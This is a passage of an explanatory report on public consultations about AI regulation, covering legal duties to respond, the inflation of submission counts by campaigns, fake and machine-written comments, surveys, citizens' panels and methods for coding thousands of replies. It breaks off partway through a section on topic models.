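# Public consultations on AI regulation: what people tell governments and what governments do with it

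## What a public consultation on AI is and what officials owe those who reply

A public consultation is a formal invitation by a government body to comment on a policy question or a draft rule. Usually anyone may reply, whether a chip maker, a trade union or an individual illustrator. Each reply is called a submission, though US agencies call it a comment. Governments have long consulted on matters such as air pollution, school closures and local taxes, and since 2023 many have also asked what they should do about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these AI consultations drew fewer than a hundred submissions, while the largest drew more than ten thousand.

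Officials' duties to people who reply vary by country and by type of consultation. In some consultations, a court can block a policy because the agency ignored a good objection. In others, officials may lawfully file the replies without mentioning them again. Anyone judging how a government treated its AI submissions therefore needs to know which rules applied.

### Notice-and-comment rulemaking in the United States

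Congress often writes laws in general terms and leaves federal agencies to settle the details by regulation. Because these regulations can carry the force of law, Congress also prescribes how agencies make them, mainly in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 553 of the Act sets out notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments, and must answer the significant ones when it issues the final version.

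Before the public sees a draft rule that would have large economic effects or raises new legal or policy issues, the agency sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. Officials there check the analysis of costs and benefits and whether the rule fits the president's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, citing the legal authority for the rule and giving either its terms or a description of the issues.

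In the comment period that follows, section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, lets interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", so an opinion alone is as admissible as a technical study. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* stresses that agencies cannot legally refuse to consider comments that only express views, although rulemaking is not a vote and agencies have other factors to weigh. Section 553 sets no length for the comment period; its 30-day rule covers the time between publishing a final rule and putting it into effect. Comment periods usually last 30 to 90 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

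When the comment period closes, the agency considers the comments, revises the draft if it sees reason to, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. This statement, usually called the preamble, contains the agency's answers to comments. *E-Rulemaking's Democratic Transformation*, by the law professor Michael Herz, argues that commenters still write in isolation, most of them just before the deadline, and that the agency still replies only in the preamble, so online filing has not turned the process into the conversation many people hoped for. Commenters should not expect a personal letter, and anyone who wants to know what became of a comment has to look in the preamble for the issue it raised, where the agency may have answered many similar comments together.

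Most rulemakings attract little notice. On 16 May 2025 the US Department of Transportation published a draft rule on its own rulemaking and enforcement procedures. It received 18 comments before the comment period closed a month later, and it issued the final rule in April 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), the department made several changes in response and added a few procedures that commenters had asked for.

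### Which comments an agency must answer

Section 553 requires agencies to consider the comments people submit, but not to answer them. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains how judges came to require answers. From the 1970s, courts treated a missing answer as a sign of poor reasoning, and in 1977 a federal appeals court faulted an agency for leaving vital questions from commenters completely unanswered. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the practice as a procedural rule in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), in a sentence that begins "An agency must consider and respond to significant comments". The Court did not need that rule to decide the case, but appeals courts have relied on the sentence ever since.

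A comment commonly counts as significant if it is relevant to the rule and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Courts have excused agencies from answering comments that are obscure, purely speculative, or buried in a long advocacy document. Courts can disagree about how to apply these tests. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same letter, in which a land conservancy warned the US Treasury that a tax rule might discourage people from donating conservation rights over their land. One court held that the Treasury had disregarded the warning. The other held that the Treasury did not have to answer, because the conservancy had not discussed the provision it objected to and had left the Treasury to guess at the connection.

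On this reasoning, whether a comment needs an individual answer depends more on how the writer ties the worry to the draft's text than on how serious the worry is. Officials would probably need to answer a comment that the draft's definition of "high-risk system" would cover hospital scheduling software, but probably not one that says AI endangers humanity without referring to any clause.

Courts enforce the duty. A person harmed by a rule can sue, and a court may set the rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, violated the constitution or skipped a required procedure. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court suspended a federal air pollution plan. The Environmental Protection Agency had drafted the plan for 23 states, but legal disputes had cut that number to about half. Industry commenters had objected that the plan might no longer be cost-effective with fewer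 states in it, and the majority found that the agency had given no reasoned reply. Four dissenting justices answered that only one comment in a voluminous file had raised the objection, and ambiguously. Levin cites the case as a warning about the duty's drawbacks, which also include slower rulemaking and an incentive for rich interest groups to overwhelm an agency with documents. Levin still defends the duty on balance because it makes decisions better informed and gives the people who lose an explanation.

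Section 553 exempts large areas of policy from the comment procedure, including general statements of policy, guidance on how an agency interprets existing law, grants, contracts, and military and foreign affairs. An agency can also skip the comment stage if it shows good cause, for example in an emergency. The exemptions matter for AI because much of what the US government has issued on it consists of strategies, reports and voluntary frameworks.

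### Requests for information

In a request for information, an agency asks for views before it has drafted a rule, and it has no general duty to answer the replies. *Expanding Public Participation With the Federal Government* (2024), from the research network Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), notes that agencies issue these requests at their own discretion, often for non-binding policies. Because the agency has not proposed a rule, it will not write a preamble in which it could respond. The 1946 Act opens final agency action to court review, so someone whose reply goes unanswered at this early stage will ordinarily have nothing to challenge.

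The largest American consultation on AI began in February 2025, when the White House asked the public which priority actions belonged in its AI Action Plan, a national strategy that President Trump had ordered the month before. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) allowed each person or institution to send one response of up to 15 pages, which the government could reuse without attribution. The notice promised respondents only that officials would take comments "into consideration" in developing the plan. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that collected the responses, later posted 10,068 of them online, but the government never committed to saying what it did with them.

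The title of a notice can mislead readers about whether an agency must respond to comments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and technology, called its AI consultations of 2023 and 2024 requests for comment. The name suggests rulemaking, but NTIA was collecting material for policy reports. The 2024 consultation concerned AI models whose weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output, anyone can download. An executive order required NTIA to consult the public on this question. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, criticised the agency for not responding to what it received. The criticism deserves consideration as a complaint about democratic practice, but it would fail as a legal complaint because NTIA had no duty to respond.

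### Britain, the European Union, Canada and Australia

Britain has no general statute like the American one, but its courts have developed standards of fairness that bind a public body once it consults. The standards date back to *Gunning*, a 1985 case about the London borough of Brent, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. Officials must consult while proposals are still at a formative stage. They must explain their reasons well enough for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time for replies, and take those replies conscientiously into account. These tests apply even to a voluntary consultation, according to Legal Action Group, a British legal charity and publisher, and courts may quash a decision that follows an unfair consultation.

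The UK Supreme Court applied these tests in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Haringey had lost part of its central funding for council tax relief and asked residents how to spread a cut in that relief. It did not mention that it could instead raise council tax, trim services or draw on reserves. According to the case summary, only about 20 of 1,287 responses mentioned any other way to fill the gap. The judges took the low number as evidence that the council had hidden the alternatives, and they declared the consultation unlawful. The claimant won little else, because the court thought it would be disproportionate to make Haringey consult again. Counts of themes in AI submissions need similar caution, because people mostly answer the questions they are asked.

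British law therefore protects a respondent's chance of being read with an open mind, but it does not require officials to answer each significant point. Under the government's consultation principles, which lack legal force, departments should publish a response within twelve weeks. The remedy is also weaker when a consultation leads to an Act of Parliament, as it would if copyright law were changed for AI training, because British courts cannot quash an Act.

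The European Union's treaties require the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consult widely with the parties concerned. Under the Commission's 2021 Better Regulation guidelines, a public consultation should last twelve weeks, and staff should summarise the replies and explain how they used them. The guidelines are internal working rules, which respondents ordinarily cannot enforce in court. Respondents also have no general right to an individual answer.

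Canada and Australia often consult through a discussion paper, in which a department sets out a problem and some options and asks for reactions. Australian law expects ministers to consult before they make regulations, but a regulation stays valid if they don't, and a discussion paper comes at an earlier stage. In Canada, consultation on draft regulations relies on a cabinet directive, and consultation on broader questions relies on departmental promises. For example, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) ran from 23 July to 23 September 2026 with a discussion paper and an anonymous survey. The department promised to review the submissions, possibly with the help of AI tools, and to publish a "What We Heard" report. Such reports summarise what people wrote, but nothing obliges the department to explain why it rejected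 a proposal.

### The five levels of public participation

Legal duties set a minimum. Practitioners use a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) to describe what a government offers beyond that minimum. The scale has five levels, each with a goal and a promise to the public (IAP2, 2018).

At the lowest level, *inform*, officials give people balanced information and promise to keep them up to date. When they *consult*, they ask for feedback on an analysis, options or a decision, and promise to listen, acknowledge concerns, and report how public input influenced the outcome. When they *involve* the public, they work with it throughout the process and promise that its concerns will be reflected in the alternatives they develop. When they *collaborate*, they treat the public as a partner in each part of the decision, including the choice of the preferred solution,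 and follow its advice as far as possible. At the highest level, *empower*, the public decides and officials carry out the decision.

Comment periods belong at the second level, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* calls "the basic minimum for public input". The same guide notes that federal agencies often cannot use the top level, because they generally may not hand over their power to decide. According to IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Public Participation Spectrum*, different levels are legitimate depending on the goals, time and resources available, and the promise attached to each is what matters. IAP2 has been revising the scale and took practitioners' views on new wording and graphics until 17 June (IAP2, 2026).

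The promise at the *consult* level goes further than the law does for most AI consultations. An American preamble keeps at least part of that promise by giving reasons on the main points. A government that requests information and then publishes a strategy that ignores the replies breaks it, though lawfully. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, applied the scale to AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. They added two steps after *consult*, "acknowledge" and "responsive", and found that all three governments reached "acknowledge" but none reached "responsive". That is a little generous to the United States and Colombia, where they found no documentation of how officials had used the feedback. By IAP2's wording, a government that does not report this has not fully consulted. The finding is perhaps harsh on Australia, which published an interim response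 linking concerns to planned measures.

### The main AI consultations, 2023 to 2026

The table lists the consultations that recur in the rest of the report. The last column gives officials' legal duty to people who replied and excludes anything officials promised or did voluntarily.

| Consultation | Year | Question | Replies | Legal duty to respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, NTIA on AI accountability | 2023 | Which policies, such as audits and assessments, would make AI systems trustworthy? | about 1,450 | No duty to answer |
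| Australia, responsible AI | 2023 | How should government support safe and responsible AI? | 510 | No duty to answer |
| Colombia, AI roadmap | 2024 | What should change in a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI? | 73 | None that Aaronson and Moreno report |
| US, NTIA on open model weights | 2024 | What are the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, and how should policy treat them? | 326 | No duty to answer |
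| UK, copyright and AI | 2024–25 | Should the law let developers train AI on protected works unless the owners opt out? | about 11,500 | Conscientious consideration; no duty to answer each point |
| US, AI Action Plan | 2025 | Which priority actions should the plan contain? | 10,068 | No duty to answer |
| Canada, national AI strategy | October 2025 | What should the new strategy contain? | over 11,300 participants | No duty to answer |
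| Canada, AI transparency | 2026 | What more should government do in five areas, among them labels for AI content and tracking of serious incidents? | no count in the department's notice | No duty to answer |

None of the American consultations in the table was a notice-and-comment rulemaking, so the strict duty to answer significant comments did not apply. Of the three consultations that drew more than 10,000 replies or participants, only the British one came with a duty that respondents could enforce in court, which was that officials conscientiously consider the replies.

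The reply counts measure slightly different things. NITRD counted 10,068 submissions after removing duplicates and those that did not address the request, while Canada's figure for 2025 counts participants. Australia's 510 covers written submissions, of which the government published 447 and kept the rest confidential. It excludes the roundtables and virtual town hall held during the consultation. Aaronson and Moreno's figures for those events add up to 549 attendances, more than the number of people and organisations who wrote in.

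## Finding out who submitted

The number of replies to a consultation is a poor guide to how many people took part, let alone who they were. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the totals on regulations.gov, the website where many US agencies take comments. People who attached a file to a comment could state how many people or organisations it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test on the docket (public file) for one Bureau of Land Management proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, has removed the question but not corrected the old totals. A 2026 proposal on federal grants still shows 496,606 comments received, though only 164,654 are online.

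A gap between the number of comments an agency receives and the number it posts doesn't always point to manipulation. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Marcum and Haddad also found that the two numbers were close for most proposed rules in a random sample of 300.

Finding out who is counted in a total requires looking at the submissions themselves. It helps to separate individuals from organisations first, then find duplicates and campaigns, then look for false identities and machine-written text. Comparing the writers' ages or occupations with those of the population makes little sense while the file still contains trade associations, repeated letters and fake identities.

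### Individuals and organisations

A submission counts once whether it comes from a single illustrator or an association of several hundred companies. The share sent by individuals varies widely between consultations. Aaronson and Moreno found that individuals sent 241 of the 326 replies to NTIA on open model weights (74%), but 161 of the 447 that Australia published (36%). In Canada's 2025 consultation on its national strategy, 83% of respondents were individuals, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*.

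Of Colombia's 73 replies, Aaronson and Moreno list one as from an individual and 42 as from academia. This is probably due in large part to the response form, which asked people which sector they worked in. Aaronson and Moreno had trouble telling who wrote personally and who wrote for an institution, and a lecturer who replied for herself would most likely appear under academia.

Individuals and organisations also tend to write about different things. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the replies about the White House's AI Action Plan using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Individuals expressed strong concern about how AI affects people's lives, while companies, academics and other groups focused more on how AI should develop, so a summary that pools all the replies will mostly describe the views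 of whichever group is larger.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had used AI to help analyse the same replies a year earlier. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, or about 93%, to individuals. Around 40% of these individuals gave either no name or an obvious pseudonym. IFP rated over 90% of the individual submissions as extremely short, non-substantive and negative. Around 95% were about AI and copyright, and many of those focused on the effects on artists.

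IFP then searched for policy ideas in only 721 submissions, all from organisations. (The file holds 755 submissions that did not come from individuals, and IFP does not explain the difference of 34.) IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations and tagged them using a list of 20 topics. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property.

The filter suited IFP's purpose, because officials drafting a plan need proposals they can carry out, and a two-line protest seldom contains one. But it kept organisations' submissions and excluded individuals' regardless of what they said. By IFP's own rating, up to a tenth of the individual submissions, perhaps as many as 930, did not fit the description of short, non-substantive and negative. That could be more than the 721 submissions IFP kept. Some of these may merely have been short and positive, but others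 probably contained proposals.

Filtering by type of submitter also made copyright less prominent. It was the main concern of nearly all the individuals, but only part of one of the 20 topics in the organisations' recommendations. IFP could have filtered by content instead, for example by keeping any submission that asks for a specific action. That would still exclude people who only report what happened to them, such as an illustrator who writes that she has lost half her commissions, even though they may tell officials something new.

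### Duplicates and organised campaigns

In a mass comment campaign, a group organises identical or nearly identical submissions and its supporters send them. Most US agencies have software that measures how similar submissions are, according to Reeve Bull, who spoke on the Regulatory Transparency Project's panel *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*. Bull was then research director of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure. If the software finds that 100,000 letters are 95% the same, staff can sort them quickly without reading every one. They should still look at the 5% that differs, because senders may have added something from their own experience.

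Campaign letters come from real people who presumably agree with them, although they did not choose the words. On the same panel, the political scientist Steven Balla explained that the organisers are often established interest groups, which also submit a long and substantive comment. Even without adding new information to the file, a campaign can give political cover to friendly officials or put pressure on hostile ones, and it lets a group show its members that it is active on their behalf.

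Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, warn in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that a high total may hide the few comments that would help improve a rule. They note that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Totals above 100,000 remain rare in US rulemaking.

A good record of a campaign shows how many distinct texts were submitted and how many people sent each one. Published files do not always contain enough information to work out both. NITRD removed duplicates from the AI Action Plan file, so the file may hide campaigns of any size.

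### False identities and the net neutrality case

The best-known case of false identities in US rulemaking dates from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules. These had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received a record number of comments, more than 22 million, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

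Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. It hired six marketing companies known as lead generators. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the companies were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead they attached real consumers' names to comments without asking them. Some names came from lists the companies already held, and one company used hacked data that had been posted online.

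On the other side, a 19-year-old student in California used automated software to send more than 7.7 million comments under false names in favour of keeping the rules. Investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million on the same side.

The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Internal documents showed that the campaign wanted so many comments in order to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and to change how they run such campaigns.

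About four in five comments were fake, roughly 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against. Officials could therefore learn little about public opinion from either the total or the balance between the two sides. Producing the fakes required only lists of names and some simple software, not a language model.

Software that finds duplicates would have grouped many of these comments, but it cannot distinguish a supporter who signed a template from a stranger whose name a company copied. Somebody has to ask the person. Agencies have mostly left victims to identify the false comments themselves. Bull explained that an agency usually removes a comment if the person named on it writes to say they did not send it, which helps only those who happen to look themselves up. The attorney general recommended that agencies block automated bulk submissions, and that advocacy groups get people's consent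 before submitting anything for them.

### Machine-written comments

Language models make it easy to word every letter in a campaign differently, so that software no longer recognises the letters as copies. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times article, describes a likely example. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's main air pollution agency voted 7 to 5 against a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 messages opposing this plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing individual advocacy letters.

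The agency's staff became suspicious. They examined language patterns and metadata and then contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Only five replied, and three of those said they had not sent a comment.

The evidence is weaker than GovTech's headline suggests. Five answers are too few to support an estimate for 20,000 messages, and the agency never concluded that AI had written the messages. It is unclear how the campaign used its AI tools. The consultant who ran the campaign says it made it easy for residents to voice real concerns about cost. Board members had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's warning that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

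The timing is more telling in a case from July 2026. The US government had proposed that transgender gun buyers state their sex assigned at birth on the purchase form, even where it conflicts with their identity documents. Until 20 July the comments overwhelmingly opposed the proposal. On 21 July supportive comments began to arrive, first by the dozen and then by the hundred, and by the end of 23 July they made up more than half the total. The news site Assigned Media found signs of machine generation in 96% of the supportive comments, in an investigation also published by The Advocate as *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* (2026). A real person may still have been behind such a comment, because people also use chatbots to express their own views. But a reversal of that size within three days suggests coordination. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake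 Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) points to several US communities where local officials have also received large numbers of seemingly fake messages, in these cases against renewable energy.

Other proceedings seem to contain almost no machine-written text. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran every comment in two recent FCC proceedings through Pangram, an AI detector, and found very few that AI had written. The researchers had an AI model write the post itself. One of the proceedings had only 61 comments, and campaigners have little reason to flood a technical proceeding that hardly anyone watches. None of these cases was a consultation on AI, so their rates of machine-written text can't be applied to submissions on AI.

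Discarding every comment that a language model helped to write would also be a mistake. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked participants to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. Those who used the model found the writing easier, whatever their education, but did not report understanding the policy any better. Education remained the strongest predictor of understanding, according to the researchers' own summary of the work. In a second test, reviewers consistently gave higher quality ratings to the comments written with the model, again at every level of education.

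Style has therefore become a poor sign of how much a writer knows. A polished comment may come from someone who has not understood the draft, and many of the short replies in the AI Action Plan file would have looked more substantial if their writers had used a chatbot. Checking whether the argument fits the proposal's text is a safer test.

Arsenault and Kreps suggest that chatbots' help may matter most to less educated people, because it could raise their comments to a level that officials take seriously. This is plausible, although no agency acted on the mock comments. The model did not favour any educational group, so it would not by itself close the gap between groups. Participants wrote because researchers had asked them to, so the experiment cannot show whether chatbots would bring new people into a real consultation.

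### Comparing the writers with the population

Even when every comment comes from a different real person, the sample has self-selection bias because it includes only people who chose to reply. According to a study by the AI company Imbue, for example, artists were 21% of the individuals who commented to NTIA on AI accountability in 2023, but only 1.6% of the US workforce.

Suppose that 90% of the artists and 50% of the other individuals raised copyright. Both rates are invented. The share of all individual commenters who raised it is then

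0.21 × 90% + 0.79 × 50% = 58%.

Reweighting corrects for the surplus of artists. Each reply gets a weight equal to its group's share of the workforce divided by the group's share of the commenters. An artist's reply counts for 1.6 ÷ 21, or about 0.08, and anyone else's for 98.4 ÷ 79, or about 1.25. The reweighted share is

0.016 × 90% + 0.984 × 50% = 51%.

This calculation assumes that the artists, nurses and drivers who wrote in resemble others in their occupations. They probably do not, because they cared enough about AI to write to a government agency. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who are not artists, 100 would raise copyright and 900 would not. If 9% of the first group and 1% of the second write in, the agency receives nine letters from each group and finds that 50% raise copyright, when the true figure is 10%.

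If the same difference in motivation applies to artists, the 90% among those who wrote corresponds to 50% of all artists. The true share across the workforce would then be about 11%, and the reweighted figure of 51% would be nearly five times the true share. This error can't be detected from the submissions, because they contain no information about people who didn't submit.

Reweighting also requires facts that many commenters withhold. In NTIA's 2024 consultation, 81 of the 241 individuals were anonymous, though some of them mentioned a profession. Aaronson and Moreno found that the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI, so dropping their replies would have shifted the apparent balance of opinion on the question NTIA was asking.

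### What representative surveys find

A survey can reach people who would never respond to a consultation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI.

The researchers also showed people pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This method, a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature by itself affects people's choices. Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the effect of either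 of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, while in China it was too small to be statistically significant.

AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. When respondents had to choose three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect, human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being and national security came next. People wanted governments to decide when AI is safe and wanted a right to complain, but they also thought rules should cover only high-risk systems. Many were ambivalent about how to regulate.

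These results suggest that the individuals who wrote to the White House were not unusual in wanting limits on AI, even if they were angrier than most. Around 95% of them wrote about copyright, but the share of Americans who would put copyright first is almost certainly much lower. Neither survey can be used to estimate that share, because Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and the results that AlgoSoc reports do not single out copyright.

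Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's occupation and their support for regulation. An official who reads a file full of letters from artists would therefore be wrong to conclude that only one threatened profession is concerned about AI. They also found that respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. Officials who listen mainly to organisations and policy professionals may therefore underestimate how much the wider public wants safety.

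Surveys also have weaknesses. Both of these used quotas to match their samples to each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education, but quotas, like reweighting, do not remove self-selection within each group. The problem is probably milder here, because few people join a survey panel out of anger about AI. Respondents also mostly choose from answers that researchers wrote in advance, so a survey can miss harms that the researchers didn't think to ask about but that a submission could describe.

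### Hearing people who do not write in

A randomly selected panel, such as a citizens' assembly, combines some of the breadth of a survey with time to think. Organisers invite people by lottery, then draw members from those who accept so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, education and region. Over several days, members question experts and campaigners, discuss the issue in facilitated small groups, and agree on recommendations. In deliberative polling, a related method, researchers survey a random sample before and after such discussions to see how opinions change.

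Self-selection affects panels too, because many people turn down the invitation. But members join because they were invited rather than because they have a grievance, and organisers can see which groups are missing and recruit from them. Panels are expensive, and they are better at weighing options than at finding rare harms, because a small panel may not include anyone who has encountered them.

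In November 2026 researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested a cheaper method, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through an online research platform and analysed the answers of 746. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in an area of AI safety. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and personal ownership of data.

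Each participant tried three procedures in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy without any discussion. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part directly, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single system.

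Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but the agents closed only a little over half the gap on the ten-point ratings. Some participants felt their agent had put their case well, while one wrote that theirs "was steamrolled".

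The results provide little evidence about how agents compare with a citizens' assembly, because no participant discussed anything with another human. When asked to imagine that comparison, people were evenly split. People who already used or liked AI were more satisfied with all three procedures, so the critics of AI who write a large share of the submissions to many consultations might well be less satisfied with an AI representative.

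In a larger experiment of 5,947 discussions among simulated people, the agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write at length, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. A lobbyist who knew this could gain an unfair advantage over an ordinary participant. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

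Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier trial, they wrote policy statements instead of dividing a budget, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* gives a possible reason for caution about any system that relies on language models to express public values. It cites The Economist's comparison of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, in which the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's and covered a narrower range of moral views.

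Interviewing real people should counteract some of that narrowing, but only for the people interviewed. If a government offered agents to anyone who signed up, the people who already write submissions would probably sign up first, so it would still have to choose participants by lottery, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do.

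## Sorting thousands of submissions by what they say

In Canada's October 2025 consultation on its national AI strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked 26 questions and received over 64,600 answers, about six from each participant. ISED sorted the answers with the help of language models and published a summary in English, as *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), and in French, as *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d’IA* (2026). According to the summary, respondents stressed the need to attract AI talent and warned of job losses and environmental damage, but it gives no count of how many people held each view.

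To count views, someone has to code the answers, which means labelling each one by its content according to fixed rules. People can do this by hand, or use software to search for chosen words, group texts by vocabulary, or ask a language model questions about each text. The four methods produce different errors, and officials often combine them.

### Coding by hand

Analysts first read a sample of answers and note the point of each passage. They group these notes into themes and write a codebook that defines each theme. In defining job loss, for example, they have to decide whether "AI will change my work" counts. They then read the remaining answers and mark every theme in each one.

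The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) mentions internal guidance that recommends a first sample of 100 to 200 answers. Some analysts instead read until they stop finding new themes. A small sample easily misses rare views. If 1% of answers contain a theme, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance of missing it, in which case the codebook will have no label for it.

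To check the coding, two people label the same answers separately and compare results. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of decisions on which they agree. It looks high for rare themes even when the coders disagree badly, because both leave most answers unlabelled. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

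Suppose two coders each find a theme in 50 of 1,000 answers, but only 15 answers are on both lists. They agree on 930 answers, or 93%. Two people who each labelled 5% of answers at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many researchers look for at least 0.6.

Kappa has critics too, because it gives coders low scores when a theme is rare and assumes that they guess when unsure, which professionals seldom do. The Department for Transport therefore reports both kappa and percentage agreement. On one of its test questions, three crowdworkers agreed on 91% of decisions, but their kappa was only 0.34. On another, two of the department's researchers built a codebook together, then coded 50 answers with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.77. They considered this good enough for one of them to code the rest alone.

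High agreement shows that coders apply the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be poor. If a codebook puts "AI took my job" and "AI may take jobs one day" under one heading, two coders can agree perfectly, but the results won't show how many people have already lost work. Hand coding is also slow and, by the department's account, typically takes over half of a consultation's budget. For very large consultations, some officials code only a sample.

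### Counting keywords

A keyword count takes much less work. An analyst lists words that indicate a theme, and a short program finds every text that contains one of them. The technology news site BetaKit did this with the Canadian answers, using four themes from the government's summary. It used text-analysis software to find common terms in the answers, and its staff refined the lists. It found language about economic growth in 35.6% of entries, ethical harms in 34.6%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

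BetaKit's word counts can't support its conclusion that Canadians are as concerned about AI's harms as they are excited about its economic benefits. BetaKit treated words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of possible concern about harm, but a company that promises "ethical AI" or wants looser privacy law uses them too. An illustrator who writes "they took my drawings and now nobody hires me" describes a harm without using either word. An answer can also mention both growth and ethics, so similar totals do not show that the public is split into two camps.

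The wording of the questions probably raised some of the counts. ISED asked what would keep Canadian research "ethically grounded" and what should change in the "business enabling environment". Respondents often repeat a question's words, and doing so here would have added to the count for ethics and, if BetaKit's list included the bare word "environment", to the count for environmental harms. "Ethics" was the most common word family in the answers, and "environment" was the sixth most common.

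BetaKit's article also gives 32% for ethical harms and doesn't explain the difference from 34.6%, which is larger than the one-point gap between ethical harms and economic growth. The article doesn't define an "entry" either, which could mean one answer or everything that one participant wrote. It reports over 89,000 mentions of economic growth. That would average about 22 for each participant who mentioned the subject, but only four for each answer that mentioned it. An entry therefore seems more likely to be one answer, in which case none of the percentages is a share of people.

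Keyword counts have these faults, but anyone with the word lists can repeat a count exactly and see why it included a given text. The method works best for distinctive terms, such as the name of a law or a company. For fears and hopes, an analyst should at least read a random sample of the texts that matched and of those that didn't.

### Topic models

With a topic model, the method that Karakanta and colleagues applied to the AI Action Plan replies, the software finds the groups of words itself, so nobody has to choose them in advance. In the best-known type, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each text is a mixture of topics, and each topic gives every word a probability. The probability of meeting a particular word in a text is then

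P(word in text) = sum over all topics of P(topic in text) × P(word in topic).

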